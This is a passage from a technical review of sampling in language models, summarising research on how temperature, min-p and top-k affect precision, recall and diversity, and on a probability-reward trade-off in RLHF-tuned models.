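Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse temperature by separating quality from coverage. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution P, such as human writing. Recall is the share of P that the model covers. A softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in the strictest sense every model covers everything. They therefore use measures that compare the reference P with the model Q at a chosen ratio λ, unrelated to the mixing weight above:

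- precision: α_λ = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), for large λ
- recall: β_λ = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ), for small λ

With λ = 0.1, a text counts as fully covered if the model gives it at least a tenth of its probability under P.

Their main theorem limits both measures at high temperatures. Suppose a share s of the vocabulary is acceptable at each of L positions, and Z is the largest difference between any two of the model's logits. At temperature T, precision is then at most

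(s · exp(Z/T))^L

and recall is at most this number divided by λ. If s is 0.1 per cent and Z is 20, the expression in brackets falls below 1 at about T = 2.9. Beyond that temperature, both limits shrink exponentially with the length of the text. At lower temperatures the precision limit is above 1 and excludes nothing, so the theorem explains why very hot models fail but not why many fail at 1.5.

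For the lower range, Verine and colleagues use a simplified model of a text with two faulty positions. At one, the language model assigns too little probability to some good tokens, and at the other it assigns some probability to bad ones. Raising the temperature reduces the first fault but worsens the second. Recall can therefore rise at first, but it eventually falls, usually below its value at T = 1.

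They tested this on Llama 3.1 models solving programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as the share of problems solved in one attempt, and recall as the additional share solved in 100 attempts. As the temperature rose, recall increased little or not at all, then fell. If tuning had strongly sharpened a base model with much higher recall, raising the tuned model's temperature should at first have restored that recall. The experiment did not include base models, so it did not test whether they had higher recall.

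Verine and colleagues propose training for recall and then lowering the temperature to regain precision. Their training losses give more weight to texts to which the model assigns low probability. When they fine-tuned the small model Olmo-1B on stories, one such loss raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent while precision stayed at about 81. On simple programming problems, the same loss raised recall from 36.6 to 48.1 but cut precision from 42.0 to 6.4. Raising the temperature added little recall even after ordinary fine-tuning on stories, which involves no human preferences, so this weak response to temperature is not specific to preference tuning.

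### Good answers ranked among bad ones

Cut-off rules such as min-p rely on good tokens having higher probabilities than bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether this holds in 14 models. They call a next token valid if at least one valid answer continues from it. A model is "order calibrated" if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, and "shape calibrated" if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it.

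Researchers tested which tokens were valid by forcing a model to use each candidate, letting it finish the text with its most likely tokens, and having a second model judge the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with "In". The token ranked 507th, "ebriated", led to a good sentence about an inebriated streetlamp, but the next token, a Chinese word, spoiled the sentence. The token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. Any cut-off low enough to include these good openings also lets in many bad ones.

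They then measured how much this mixed order reduces variety. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80 per cent of answers valid. They also built an "oracle" that, for the first two steps, drew only from tokens labelled valid and then sampled normally. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40 with the oracle, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with either top-p or plain temperature. The spread of each figure was between 0.11 and 0.15, so the ranking of the ordinary methods is uncertain.

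Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that temperature can fail even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Suppose there are two valid tokens, and each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the probability of the one ranked above it. The fraction must be very small to make the third token, which is invalid, very unlikely, but this makes the second token unlikely too. The model then effectively uses only one of its two valid tokens. Over m such choices, a model that keeps nearly all its answers valid is limited to about 1 in 2^m of the valid answers, or roughly 0.1 per cent when m is 10.

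Cutting off the tail can solve this problem if valid tokens all rank above invalid ones. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step reached perfect validity and perfect diversity at its best temperature. The aligned model's probabilities therefore contained all the missing variety in this task, but adjusting temperature alone couldn't recover it. The same kind of cut-off fell short on lists of random numbers whose sum had to stay below a limit, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

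Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of tokens by probability, so if alignment tuning were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, a base model and its aligned version would be equally well order calibrated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured order in both base and aligned models but left open how much tuning contributes to either fault. Comparing each base model with its aligned version on identical text would show whether tuning moves good alternatives below bad ones or keeps the base model's order.

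### Likelihood and reward

Sampling from a preference-tuned model also involves a trade-off between the quality of a collection of samples and its probability. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) starts from the tilted optimum π*, for which log π*(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant. In a large sample from π*, the average of log π*(y) is almost certain to be close to minus the entropy of π*, which is fixed. The averages of log π_ref(y) and r(y)/β must therefore have a nearly constant sum. If one large sample has a higher average reward than another from the same model, its texts must be less likely on average under the reference model.

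Tan and colleagues tested an RLHF version of Llama 2 7B with five cut-off methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Individual texts that were more likely under the reference model tended to get higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.38 between log-probability and reward. Across resampled collections of texts, however, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93, so collections of less likely texts had higher average rewards.

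Higher temperatures gave less likely texts with higher average rewards. The theorem alone does not predict this, because it describes samples from the unaltered aligned model. Raising the temperature lowers the average of log π*(y), so the sum is no longer constant and both parts can fall. Tan and colleagues derive their prediction from a special case in which the sampling method changes only the reference part of the formula, but an ordinary temperature also divides the reward part. The rise in reward is therefore an empirical result for this model between T = 0.5 and T = 1.5, and the reward would presumably fall at temperatures high enough to produce nonsense.
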